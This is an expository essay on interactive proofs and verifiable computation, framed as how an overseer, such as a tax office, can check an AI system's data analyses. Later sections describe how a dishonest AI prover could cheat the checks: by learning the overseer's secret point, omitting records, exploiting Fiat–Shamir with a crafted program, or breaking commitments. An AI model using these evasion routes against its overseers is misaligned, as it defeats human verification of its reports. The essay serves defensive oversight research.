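In the 1980s, most researchers believed that interaction and randomness added only a little to NP, and few expected coNP to have interactive proofs. In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, Fortnow and Sipser (1988) gave evidence for this view. They constructed an oracle, a function that everyone can query but nobody can inspect, and proved that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs when all parties may query it. Nearly all proof techniques in the field worked equally well with any oracle, so those techniques could not prove that coNP has interactive proofs. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls that he and Sipser also conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle.

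According to Babai's account, which draws on e-mails of the time, Noam Nisan told a few colleagues on 27 November 1989 that the permanent of a matrix has a proof with several provers, whom the verifier questions separately. The permanent is at least as hard to compute as the number of satisfying assignments. The same oracle also ruled out proofs with several provers for coNP, so Nisan's method had to fail with some oracles. That raised the hope of a proof with a single prover.

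Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff, working in Chicago with Nisan's ideas, found an interactive proof on 11 December, and they and Nisan announced it by e-mail two days later. They presented the work at a conference in 1990. They believed it was the first result to contradict what had been proved relative to a previously published oracle. The oracle result does not rule out arithmetization, because arithmetization uses the formula itself and an oracle provides no formula.

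The original protocol worked only on permanents, so other counting problems first had to be translated into permanents using a theorem of Leslie Valiant. Babai and Fortnow, and independently Adi Shamir, then showed how to arithmetize a formula and count its satisfying assignments directly, which is the version textbooks now teach.

The December result raised the question of which problems have interactive proofs. Every problem that has one is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Katz explains why in *Notes on Complexity Theory, Lecture 19* (2011). A computer can calculate the highest probability with which any prover can succeed by exploring all possible conversations between the prover and the verifier, choosing the prover's best message at each of its turns and averaging over the verifier's random choices.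 This may take exponential time, but the computer only has to keep one conversation in memory at a time.

According to Babai, probably more than a dozen people were trying to prove that interactive proofs reach this limit, and they knew the first e-mail would end the race. Shamir sent it on 26 December. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

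### Formulas with alternating quantifiers

To prove this, it is enough to handle one problem, because all others in PSPACE can be translated into it. The problem is to decide whether a statement such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ the formula is true" holds. Questions about winning strategies in games have this form, because a player needs a good reply to every move the opponent makes. In arithmetic, "for every x" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes the combination of those values by the rule for OR.

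Each of these steps multiplies two polynomials, so the degree in the remaining variables can double with every quantifier. After 60 quantifiers, it could exceed a billion billion, and the verifier couldn't read the prover's message. Shamir solved this by replacing the variables with fresh copies after each "for every", so that no copy passes through more than two of these steps. Alexander Shen later found a simpler method. Because x² equals x when x is 0 or 1, he could replace a polynomial with one that has the same values at 0 and 1 but degree at most 1. For example, 2 + X − X² becomes the constant 2. To check such a replacement at a challenge r, the verifier asks for the original polynomial Q, tests whether (1 − r)Q(0) + rQ(1) equals the value the prover has to defend, and continues with Q at a new random point. In Katz's version, a statement with 60 quantifiers takes 1,890 rounds, and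 the soundness error is at most (3mn + n²)/p.

### The honest prover's work

These results put no limit on the honest prover's work. In the #SAT protocol, the obvious method is for the prover to sum over all 2^n assignments. Better methods exist for many formulas, but nobody knows how to count satisfying assignments in polynomial time, so the honest prover may need exponential time. The slides of *Lecture 4* call the protocol impractical for this reason.

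A prover that knows a formula is unsatisfiable faces the same difficulty. It knows that g is zero at every truth assignment, but the verifier will ask about other points. For example, the formula x₁ AND NOT x₁ becomes x₁ − x₁², which is zero at 0 and 1 but 40 at 57 modulo 101. To answer questions about such values for a long formula, the prover has to solve problems as hard as exact counting. Lund and colleagues asked whether a prover could prove unsatisfiability if it could only decide whether formulas are satisfiable, and *Lecture 4* lists this as an open problem.

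A program can act as the prover in a protocol if the prover only has to solve problems of the kind the program is meant to solve. In the protocol for permanents, the prover can answer every question by computing the permanents of some matrices. Someone with an untrusted program for permanents can therefore act as the verifier and use the program as the prover. With high probability, this either confirms the program's result or shows that the program is wrong about some matrix. A protocol of the kind that Lund and colleagues asked for would allow the same test for programs that decide satisfiability.

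For practical use, *Lecture 4* suggests looking for easier problems and applying sumcheck to them without translating them into #SAT. Counting the triples of firms that all paid one another is one such problem. An AI system that reports the count honestly has already computed it.

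## How much of the data must the overseer read?

The tax office has no short formula for its billion payments, so the official's computer has to read all of them to compute the value it needs in the last step of sumcheck. But it only has to read them once, it can do so before anyone asks a question, and it can discard each payment as soon as it has processed it.

*Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) presents protocols of this kind for cloud customers, whose data pass through their own computers on the way to the cloud. Thaler's 2013 thesis, *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, describes a business that can't store its billions of daily transactions.

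### A polynomial through the data

Suppose there are only four firms, A to D, and they made 3, 1, 4 and 2 payments. Numbering the firms in binary puts them at the positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The polynomial

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂

has the values 3, 1, 4 and 2 at these positions. It also has a value everywhere else. At (5, 7), for example, it is −6, which is 95 modulo 101.

A low-degree extension of a table is a polynomial of small degree that agrees with the table at every position in the table. The extension above is multilinear, meaning its degree in each variable is at most one. Every table with 2^d entries has exactly one multilinear extension in d variables. A table of a million firms needs 20 variables, because 2^20 is just over a million, and the unused positions get a count of zero.

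An error in one entry changes the extension almost everywhere. If the table listed three payments for firm C instead of four, the extension would change by −x₁(1 − x₂). This change is zero only if x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 1, so modulo 101 the two extensions differ at 10,000 of the 10,201 possible points. Checking one random entry in the table would find the error only one time in four.

### The update rule

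Before it reads the first record, the overseer picks a random point r = (r₁, …, r_d) and keeps it secret. It then calculates f(r) without ever writing down f. Each position i in the table has a weight χᵢ(r), which is a product with one factor for each binary digit of i. The factor is rⱼ if digit j is 1, and 1 − rⱼ if it is 0. The overseer starts with T = 0. When a record adds an amount δ to the entry at position i, it makes the update

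T ← T + δ·χᵢ(r).

After the last record, T equals f(r). The table shows the calculation for r = (5, 7).

| Firm | Position | Weight | Weight at (5, 7) | Payments | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0) | (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| B | (0,1) | (1 − r₁)r₂ | −28 | 1 | −28 |
| C | (1,0) | r₁(1 − r₂) | −30 | 4 | −120 |
| D | (1,1) | r₁r₂ | 35 | 2 | 70 |

The contributions add up to −6. If the first three payments come from C, A and D, then T goes from 0 to −30, then −6, then 29.

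The rule works because the extension is linear in the data. As a polynomial in r, each weight is 1 at its own position and 0 at every other position in the table, so multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives the multilinear extension. Once r is fixed, the weights are fixed numbers, and each record adds its share to T regardless of what the other records contain. The records can therefore arrive in any order, and a correction is a record with a negative amount.

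For a million firms, the overseer stores the 20 coordinates of r and the value T, which take 168 bytes as 64-bit numbers. Each payment takes about 20 multiplications to process.

### Checking a sum of squares

The squares of the four counts add up to 30, which is the number of ordered pairs of payments made by the same firm, including each payment paired with itself. Together with the total of 10, this gives the variance of the counts, 30/4 − (10/4)² = 1.25.

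An overseer with little memory can keep a running total of payments, but not a running sum of the squares of the firms' payment counts. When a firm that has made *a* payments makes another, the sum of squares rises by 2*a* + 1, and the overseer has no room to store *a* for every firm. To compute the sum in one pass without help, it would need memory proportional to the number of possible firms.

With help, the overseer can run sumcheck on the polynomial f², which has the values 9, 1, 16 and 4 at the four positions. To get the value of f² at r, it only has to square T at the end. The multilinear extension of the squared counts would have the same sum, but the overseer couldn't update that extension's value at r record by record, for the same reason that it can't keep a running sum of squares.

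The AI system claims that the sum is 30 and sends 10 + 8X + 2X², which is f² summed over x₂. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 20, which add up to 30, so the first test passes. The overseer reveals its first coordinate, 5, where the polynomial equals 100. The AI system answers with f(5, X)², which is (8 − 2X)². Its values at 0 and 1 are 64 and 36, which add up to 100. This second polynomial equals 36 at the overseer's second coordinate, 7, which matches the square of the stored value, −6, so the overseer accepts.

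Suppose the AI system has lost one of C's payments and runs the protocol correctly on the counts 3, 1, 3 and 2. It claims a sum of 23 and sends 10 + 2X + X², which passes. This polynomial equals 45 at 5, and the next message, (3 + 3X)², passes too. But at 7 the second polynomial equals 576, or 71 modulo 101, while the overseer has 36, so the check fails. The overseer would miss the lost payment at 299 of the 10,201 possible points modulo 101, or 2.9%. The general bound for sumcheck gives any cheating strategy at most a 4/101 chance of success. For a million firms and the prime 2^61 − 1, that bound is below 2 in 10^17.

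### From range sums to distinct counts

The stored value does not depend on the question, so the overseer can choose the question after the data are gone. Cormode, Thaler and Yi point out that many of these queries would be easy if the overseer knew them before reading the data. The table shows how many numbers are stored or transmitted, ignoring constant factors. In it, u is the number of possible keys, such as firm numbers.

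| Question | Overseer's memory | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Total over a range of keys | log u | log u |
| Matching pairs between two tables (join size) | log u | log u |
| Sum of k-th powers | log u | k log u |
| Look up all k nonzero entries in a range | log u | log u + k |
| All keys with more than a share φ of the total | log u | (1/φ) log u |
| Number of distinct keys | log u | log² u |

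The number of distinct keys has this cost if the number of records is of the same order as u.

The total over a range is the sum of each count times its entry in a second table, which has ones inside the range and zeros outside. For firms C and D, the extension of this second table is x₁. The AI system proves that f·x₁ adds up to 6, and the overseer calculates that x₁ is 5 at r without reading any data. The overseer can do this quickly even for a range of 100,000 firms, because it can split the range into a few dozen blocks in which the last digits take every possible value. In each block, the factors for each of those digits add up to (1 − rⱼ) + rⱼ = 1, so those digits drop out of the calculation.

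To check a join between two tables, such as one that matches invoices to payments by reference number, the overseer keeps the value of each table's extension at the same point. In the last step of sumcheck, the overseer compares the AI system's number with the product of these two values.

A list of the largest payers may omit some, so the AI system has to show that every firm on the list reaches the threshold and that no other firm does. It divides the firms into halves, quarters and so on, and reports the total for each block. If a block's total is below the threshold, no firm in it can reach the threshold, so the AI system doesn't divide that block further. With a threshold of 1% of all payments, at most 100 blocks of the same size can reach it, so the AI system reports at most about 4,000 blocks for a million firms. The overseer combines the reported blocks into a single fingerprint and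 compares it with one it kept while reading the data.

Counting distinct payers is harder because the function that turns 0 into 0 and every positive count into 1 needs a polynomial whose degree is at least the largest count. If one firm made 50,000 payments, each message would contain about 50,000 numbers. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, avoid this with a larger table that has a row for each firm, a column for each payment, and a 1 where that firm made that payment. The prover merges the columns with the rule for OR, and after each merger Shen's method reduces the degree to one again in each variable. The number of rounds grows with the square of the logarithm, but the messages stay short.

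The same idea covers the triples of firms that all paid one another. Suppose the official can read a list in which each pair of firms that paid each other appears once. Let f be the extension of the table with a 1 for each such pair, in both orders. Then the sum runs over

f(x, y)·f(y, z)·f(x, z),

where x, y and z each stand for the 20 digits of a firm's number. This is a polynomial in 60 variables with degree 2 in each. For the last step the overseer needs f at three points, and it can keep all three values in the same pass. The raw payments would not do as input, because a pair with five payments would count as 5 instead of 1. Someone would have to supply the list of pairs or prove that it follows from the payments.

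Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) gives a protocol for general matrix products in which the overseer's memory grows only with the logarithm of the matrix size.

### Checking a regression

Least-squares regression looks for the coefficients that best predict one column of a table from the others, by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Let X be the matrix of predictors, with a row for each record, and y the column to predict. The best coefficients β are the solutions of the normal equations,

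XᵀX β = Xᵀy,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

For a straight line fitted to the points (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 5), X has a column of ones and a column with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The normal equations are 4β₀ + 6β₁ = 10 and 6β₀ + 14β₁ = 21. If the AI system reports an intercept of 0.7 and a slope of 1.2, the overseer can substitute them and see that both equations hold. If it reported the same intercept with a slope of 1.3, the left side of the first equation would be 10.6 instead of 10, and the overseer would reject the answer.

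The overseer can easily check the coefficients if it knows XᵀX and Xᵀy, whose entries are sums over all records. With 20 predictors it needs only 230 such sums, and it can compute them itself, without a prover, as it reads the data.

With a billion records and 1,000 predictors, however, computing XᵀX takes about 5 × 10^14 multiplications. The AI system can instead send the matrix and prove it correct. In Thaler's protocol for matrix products, the overseer evaluates the extension of the claimed matrix at a random point (s, t). That value should equal the sum, over all records i, of f(i, s)·f(i, t), where f is the extension of X. Sumcheck reduces checking this sum to checking the values of f at (r, s) and (r, t), which the overseer has kept from its pass over the data. The overseer checks Xᵀy in the same way, using a stored value for y. In total, it does a few multiplications for each of the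 10^12 table entries, then a million more to test the coefficients.

Because the protocol uses a finite field, the data must be whole numbers, such as amounts in cents. Statistical software returns rounded coefficients, which satisfy the equations only approximately. The overseer can make the final comparison in ordinary arithmetic and decide what difference to allow. But if some predictors nearly duplicate one another, even badly wrong coefficients can produce only a small difference.

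Hickey and Cormode (2018), in *Cheap Checking for Cloud Computing*, built protocols for least-squares regression, principal component analysis and linear discriminant analysis out of simpler ones for elementary statistics. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most, and linear discriminant analysis looks for the combination of variables that best separates known groups. They report that the proofs add only a small overhead to reporting the result.

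### Speed in practice

Both 2011 teams wrote programs for the two parties and tested them on artificial data, using arithmetic modulo 2^61 − 1. They ran most of the tests on one core of an AMD Opteron machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Task | Size | Prover | Overseer, reading the data | Overseer's memory and messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, many rounds | up to billions of records | 20–21 million records a second | about 21 million records a second | under 1 KB |
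| Sum of squares, one message | up to billions of records | 350,000–750,000 a second | over 20 million a second | under 1 MB |
| Distinct count, many rounds | 65,000 to 17 million records | 17,000 a second, falling to 8,000 | 3–5 million a second | a few KB |
| Matrix times vector, one message | 10,000 × 10,000 entries | 1.6 seconds in all | 4.3 seconds in all | 78 KB each |

At these speeds, each side needs about 50 seconds to process a billion payments when the query is a sum of squares. Checking the proof afterwards took less than a millisecond. When Cormode, Thaler and Yi altered parts of a proof or computed it for slightly different data, the overseer's program rejected it every time. They estimated that the prover would need about 200 minutes for a terabyte of internet addresses, roughly as long as it takes to read that much data from a disk.

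Distinct counts are much slower to prove. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler expected their prover to process about 4,500 records a second on a stream of a billion, which would take about 62 hours. A method for arbitrary computations processed only 200 to 300 records a second on the same task.

In the one-message versions, the prover sends a single longer proof and the overseer doesn't reply. For most such protocols, the overseer's memory multiplied by the length of the proof has to be at least about the size of the table. With a billion keys, the memory and the proof could each be about 32,000 numbers. For the matrix in the table above, the prover sends nothing beyond the answer. The overseer could reduce its memory to about 8 kilobytes by accepting a 1.5-megabyte proof, but the prover's time would rise to about a minute.

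These protocols save the overseer memory more than time. For the tasks in the experiments, reading the data and updating the stored value took about as long as computing the answer directly would have on a machine with enough fast memory. The official's computer could probably compute a sum of squares over a million firms by itself, since a million counters fit easily into memory. The protocols save it time when computing the answer takes far more work than one pass over the data, as with questions about triples of firms or a regression with many predictors.

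### What the overseer has to protect

The guarantee covers only the records that the overseer read. If the AI system supplies the records and leaves out a thousand of them, the stored value will match the incomplete data and the proof will pass. The overseer therefore has to get the data directly from the source, for example as the banks deliver it, before or while passing it to the AI system. If a bank's records are false, the proof shows only that the calculation on them was correct.

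The point r must also stay secret until the protocol reveals it. A prover that knew r was (5, 7) could replace the true counts with 3, 6, 4 and 6. The extension of these counts also equals −6 at r, so the overseer would accept 97 as the sum of squares instead of 30. An overseer that runs on the same machine as the AI system, or writes r to a log that the AI system can read, has no protection against this.

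The overseer can use each point for only one exchange, because it reveals nearly all of the point's coordinates along the way. It can check several questions with the same point if it runs them side by side, one round at a time. But if the answer to one question prompts another, the second needs a fresh point, which the overseer must have chosen before it read the data. Storing 1,000 points for a million firms takes only 168 kilobytes. Time is a bigger problem, since every payment then requires 1,000 updates, and the pass over a billion payments takes about 13 hours instead of 50 seconds. When the points run out, the overseer has to read the data again.

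In one-message proofs, the overseer can use the same secret for many queries because it sends the prover nothing, as long as the prover never learns whether the overseer accepted. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler also consider it reasonable to reuse a point in interactive protocols if the user only wants to detect a faulty program, but an overseer that has to allow for deliberate deception can't rely on this.

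### When the overseer never sees the data

If the AI system already has the dataset, or the dataset is too large or too confidential for the overseer to read even once, someone else can read it instead. A bank could pick a random point, calculate the value of its data's extension there, and give both to the official in private. The official has to trust the bank to do this correctly and not to tell the AI system the point. In *Streaming Verification of Outsourced Computation*, Cormode, Chakrabarti and colleagues mention cryptographic tools for this setting, in which the data's owner, the server and the clients who ask questions are separate parties. The owner could also publish a commitment, a short cryptographic message that fixes the dataset so that nobody can change it later. A commitment from the AI system would show only that the system hadn't switched datasets afterwards.

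Without such help, the overseer can still look up a few records. Interactive proofs of proximity are protocols for a verifier that reads only a small part of the data. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced the idea in 2004, and Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson developed it in 2013. As *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains, these protocols offer a weaker guarantee, because the verifier only has to reject data that are far from satisfying the claim. The distance is usually the share of entries that would have to change to make the claim true. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) explains that a verifier that can't read the whole input can be sure only that the statement is close to a correct one. According to a theorem in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023), such proofs exist for every property that a regularly built network of logic gates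 can test, though the resources they need depend on the network's size and number of layers.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies the basic case, a claim about the share of ones in a long string of zeros and ones. Suppose the AI system claims that 30% of the billion payments were late, but the true share is 35%. The overseer picks 10,000 random payments and asks which of them were late. It accepts only if the answers give a share within two percentage points of the claim. About 3,500 of these payments were late, so the AI system has to lie about roughly 300 of them to be accepted. After the answers arrive, the overseer picks 100 of the 10,000 at random and looks them up. The answers match all 100 records with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. The overseer reads 100 records instead of the 10,000 it would need for its own estimate.

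In general, let g be the gap between the error the overseer must tolerate and the error it must detect. The overseer reads about 1/g records and the AI system about 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be substantially lower. They also shorten the messages by having the AI system send only the number of late payments in the sample, instead of a list of answers, and then prove that number. When the AI system also reads only a sample, an honest claim can fail by bad luck, and they show that no protocol of this kind can eliminate this risk.

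Like the spot checks it builds on, the method works for shares and for averages of values with known limits, but not for exact totals. The overseer must also get the few records it reads from a source the AI system doesn't control, such as the banks' own files.

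## Can any program be checked this way, and at what cost?

Each protocol so far handles one kind of question, and a new kind would need a new polynomial. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a single protocol that works for every program that finishes within a known number of steps. It runs sumcheck once for each layer of the program's arithmetic. If the program has a suitable shape, the protocol is doubly efficient, meaning that the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the program. Their paper's title includes the phrase "interactive proofs for muggles" because the prover needs no magical computing power.

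The protocol treats the program as an arithmetic circuit, which is a stack of layers of gates with the data at the bottom and the output at the top. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Loops become repeated copies of the same gates. Comparing two numbers takes many gates, because the circuit has to work with their binary digits.

### One layer as a sum over the next

Number the layers from the output, layer 0, down to the data. Let Vᵢ be the multilinear extension of the values in layer i, so that Vᵢ(z) is the value of gate z when z is a gate's binary number. Two adjacent layers are then linked by the formula

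Vᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, x, y)·(Vᵢ₊₁(x) + Vᵢ₊₁(y)) + multᵢ(z, x, y)·Vᵢ₊₁(x)·Vᵢ₊₁(y)],

where x and y run over all gate numbers in the layer below. The polynomials addᵢ and multᵢ describe the wiring. The first is the extension of a table that has a 1 wherever gate z adds the values of gates x and y, and the second does the same for multiplication.

When z is a gate's number, every term but one is zero, and the remaining term is that gate's calculation. Both sides have degree at most one in each digit of z and agree at every gate number, so they agree at every other point. The verifier can therefore ask about a random point z and use sumcheck to check the sum on the right.

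### A run on four numbers

Take the payment counts 3, 1, 4 and 2 again. Suppose a program adds the first two, multiplies the last two, and multiplies the results, which gives 4 × 8 = 32. The middle layer has the values 4 and 8 at positions 0 and 1, so V₁(z) = 4 + 4z. The output gate multiplies position 0 by position 1, so its wiring polynomial is (1 − x)y. The AI system's claim is that

(1 − x)·y·V₁(x)·V₁(y)

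adds up to 32 over the four settings of x and y.

With arithmetic modulo 101 and the challenges 5 and 7, the honest messages are 32 − 32X² and 20Y + 20Y². The overseer must then check the claim that the product equals 9 at x = 5 and y = 7. It can compute the wiring factor, (1 − 5) × 7 = −28, but it has not seen the middle layer, so the AI system sends the claimed values V₁(5) = 24 and V₁(7) = 32. The product −28 × 24 × 32 equals 9 modulo 101.

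The overseer now has two claims about the middle layer and merges them into one, much as sumcheck merges two half-sums. The line 5 + 2t passes through 5 at t = 0 and 7 at t = 1. The AI system sends V₁ along this line, which is 24 + 8t. The overseer checks the values at t = 0 and t = 1 against the two claims, then picks a random t. If it picks t = 3, the only claim left is that V₁(11) = 48.

A dishonest system could have stated 48 and 16 instead of 24 and 32, since both pairs have the same product. It would then have had to send 48 − 32t for the line, which agrees with the true polynomial only at t = 41. At t = 3, it would have to justify 53 instead of 48.

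The formula now expresses V₁(11) in terms of the data. The addition gate has weight 1 − 11 = −10 and the multiplication gate has weight 11, so V₁(11) = −10 × (3 + 1) + 11 × (4 × 2) = 48. Another run of sumcheck and another merger leave one claim about the extension of the data at one random point. Cormode and colleagues note that the overseer can prepare for this claim in a single pass over the data, as it did for the sum of squares.

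### Depth and wiring

Let S be the number of gates, D the number of layers and n the number of inputs. The exchange takes about D log S rounds and sends about as many numbers. If the circuit's wiring is simple, the overseer's work grows with n + D log S, apart from small factors. The soundness error is at most a constant times D log S/|F|. The original analysis showed only that the prover's time is polynomial in S. Cormode and colleagues reduced it to S log S, and a later system called Libra reduced it to a constant multiple of S.

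In a program with 100 layers of about a billion gates each, checking each layer takes 60 rounds of sumcheck and one merger. The AI system sends 211 numbers per layer, or about 170 kilobytes in all. With arithmetic modulo 2^61 − 1, the soundness error is below one in 10^14. The overseer reads the data and does perhaps 100,000 multiplications, while the program does 100 billion operations.

The overseer saves no work if the program is deep. A circuit that adds a billion payments one after another has a billion layers, and checking the proof would take the overseer far more work than doing the addition. If the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, it has 30 layers. Matrix products, sorting and most summary statistics can take this shallow form, but a simulation in which each step depends on the previous one usually can't.

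The wiring also has to be simple. At the end of each layer the overseer must evaluate addᵢ and multᵢ at a random point. When gate z adds gates 2z and 2z + 1, as in the pairwise sum, the wiring polynomial is a product with one factor

zⱼxⱼyⱼ + (1 − zⱼ)(1 − xⱼ)(1 − yⱼ)

for each digit of z, multiplied by (1 − x)y for the extra last digit of x and y. That takes fewer than 200 multiplications for a billion gates. If the wiring follows no pattern, the overseer has to go through a table with an entry for every gate, which takes about as long as running the program.

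The remedy is preprocessing, in which the overseer reads the whole circuit once and keeps a short representation of it for later checks. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, say that some step of this kind is necessary to check a general circuit in less time than it takes to read the circuit. Preprocessing saves time for a tax office that runs the same program on every month's payments, but not if the AI system writes a new program for every question and the office uses it once.

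One way around this is to use the same processor circuit for every program and treat the program as part of the circuit's input. A program's text is usually far shorter than the list of steps it runs through. Jolt, a system that Arasu Arun, Srinath Setty and Justin Thaler introduced in 2023, takes this approach with RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions.

### Values the overseer has never seen

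Many calculations are easier to check than to carry out using only additions and multiplications. To divide 17 by 5, the AI system can supply the quotient 3 and the remainder 2, and the circuit checks that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 and that 2 is less than 5. The circuit must also check that the quotient is small. Otherwise the system could supply the quotient 84 and the remainder 1, because 5 × 84 + 1 is also 17 modulo 101.

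These extra values aren't in the data, so the overseer has nothing stored to compare them with at the end. If the system could choose them after seeing the challenges, it could make a false claim pass the check, so it has to send a commitment to them at the start.

A common method is the hash tree. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short string, and nobody should be able to find two inputs that give the same string. The system hashes its values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one 32-byte string is left. To reveal one of a billion values later, it sends the value and the 30 strings that link it to that final string, less than a kilobyte in total.

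The last step of sumcheck requires a value of the whole table's extension, though, and a few revealed entries don't determine it. So the system first expands the table with an error-correcting code, so that any two different tables differ in a large share of their encoded positions. The overseer then opens a few dozen random positions and tests whether they fit the value the system states. This spot check can detect even a single altered entry because the code spreads the change across many positions.

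Most general systems commit to every intermediate value of the run. That also removes the problem of depth. Let eᵢ be the difference between the committed result of step i and the correct result for the committed inputs of that step. Every eᵢ should be zero. Their plain sum isn't a safe test because errors can cancel, so the overseer draws a random point r and asks for

Σ eᵢ·χᵢ(r),

with the same weights χᵢ as in the update rule for streaming data. If any step is wrong, this sum is zero with probability at most log S/|F|. One run of sumcheck covers all steps at once, in about 30 rounds for a billion of them, whether or not they depend on one another. Further checks establish that each step used the right earlier values.

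### Replacing the overseer with a hash

The Fiat–Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, turns a live exchange into a file that anyone can check. Wherever the overseer would send a random challenge, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the challenge. The prover can't choose the challenge first and then fit its polynomial to it, because changing the polynomial changes the hash.

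However, the prover can try many polynomials in private until one gives a lucky challenge. In the 60-variable sum with degree 2, a false first polynomial modulo 2^61 − 1 has at most two lucky challenges, so the prover needs about 2^60 attempts. A thousand machines, each computing a billion hashes a second, would need about two weeks. This soundness error is therefore too high for a file, though it is more than adequate in a live exchange. Guan and colleagues give the usual targets: an error of 2^−40 is enough in a live exchange, where the overseer sees every failed attempt, while Flock, a recent non-interactive system, aims to make cheating take about 2^128 attempts.

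### A proof of a false statement

The standard security argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no program could compute, but real hash functions are short programs. Cryptographers had known for two decades that this difference can make a protocol insecure, but their examples were protocols they had designed to fail.

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a protocol that people use, a Fiat–Shamir version of the layer-by-layer protocol with a commitment to extra inputs. They constructed a program and a valid-looking proof that the program gave an output it had not given. The method works for any choice of hash function.

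The weak point is the first challenge. Suppose a program has two outputs, a and b. Their extension at r is (1 − r)a + rb, and the protocol begins by comparing the claimed and the real outputs at a single point r. With Fiat–Shamir, r is the hash of material that the prover already has, so a program can calculate r too. A dishonest prover writes a program that does so and outputs r and r − 1. These are never both zero. But their extension at r is

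(1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0,

so the prover can claim that both outputs were zero. At r, this false claim matches the real outputs. Everything the prover has to show from then on is true, and it can follow the protocol honestly to the end. In a live exchange the trick fails because the overseer draws r after the prover has fixed the program.

The three researchers also found a version of the attack that is more worrying for an overseer of AI systems. For any program and any output, even a wrong one, they can build a second program that computes the same function, along with a proof that it gave the chosen output. Running the second program on test cases would reveal nothing wrong. The practical attacks require the prover to choose the program's code, as an AI system does when it writes an analysis and then proves the result. An overseer who chooses the program independently is safer, although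 the paper also describes attacks with programs that don't depend on the hash function. Those attacks require very deep circuits or extra assumptions.

One defense is to use a hash that takes more layers to compute than the program is allowed to have. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another, a modified transform that adds a kind of proof of work. They proved that it stops the known type of attack in an idealized model, but the proof does not rule out new types of attack. An overseer present during the audit has the simpler option of sending its own random challenges.

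### Proofs and arguments

A proof in the strict sense is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. Interactive sumcheck and the layer-by-layer protocol are proofs when the overseer has read the data itself. Their soundness comes from the limit on how many roots a nonzero polynomial can have, so it would hold even if someone found a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

An argument is sound only against provers that can't break some piece of cryptography. Proof systems that use commitments or Fiat–Shamir are arguments, and they include nearly all those in commercial use. With an argument, the overseer has to consider how capable the AI system is, because an AI system that could break the commitment could prove anything.

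That question became more pressing on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that 3-SAT, satisfiability for formulas with three literals per clause, takes exponential time in the number of variables. The refutation does not affect sumcheck itself. It could in principle affect commitments, because a search for two inputs with the same hash can be written as a satisfiability problem. In practice, however, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for formulas with more than 10^10000 variables. Hash trees therefore remain the least worrying commitments.

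Elliptic-curve commitments face a more serious threat. Points on an elliptic curve can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. To commit to the numbers 3 and 5, the prover publishes 3P + 5Q for two fixed points P and Q. If the prover learns that Q = 7P, it can reveal 10 and 4 instead, because 3 + 5 × 7 and 10 + 4 × 7 are both 38, so both pairs give the commitment 38P. Finding the 7 is the discrete logarithm problem. According to Guan and colleagues, a paper of 28 October by Akshima, Renas Bacho and others uses the refutation to solve this problem in subexponential time, meaning that the time grows more slowly than any exponential in the length of the numbers. That growth rate alone doesn't determine how hard today's curves are to break.

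In early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to cryptography that resists quantum computers, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect systems now in use. It told organizations to record their use of most elliptic curves and of pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves and gives some of the shortest proofs. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curve and the other method that the new advisory still permits. In their public statement, the agencies say they see no "immediate and widespread threat".

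An overseer can avoid these curves in a new system without settling that disagreement. The 2025 versions of Jolt used a pairing-based commitment on a curve of about this size. If such a curve were broken, finished audits would still stand, because the commitment only has to hold until the overseer accepts. But a saved proof would lose its value if nobody could establish when it was made.

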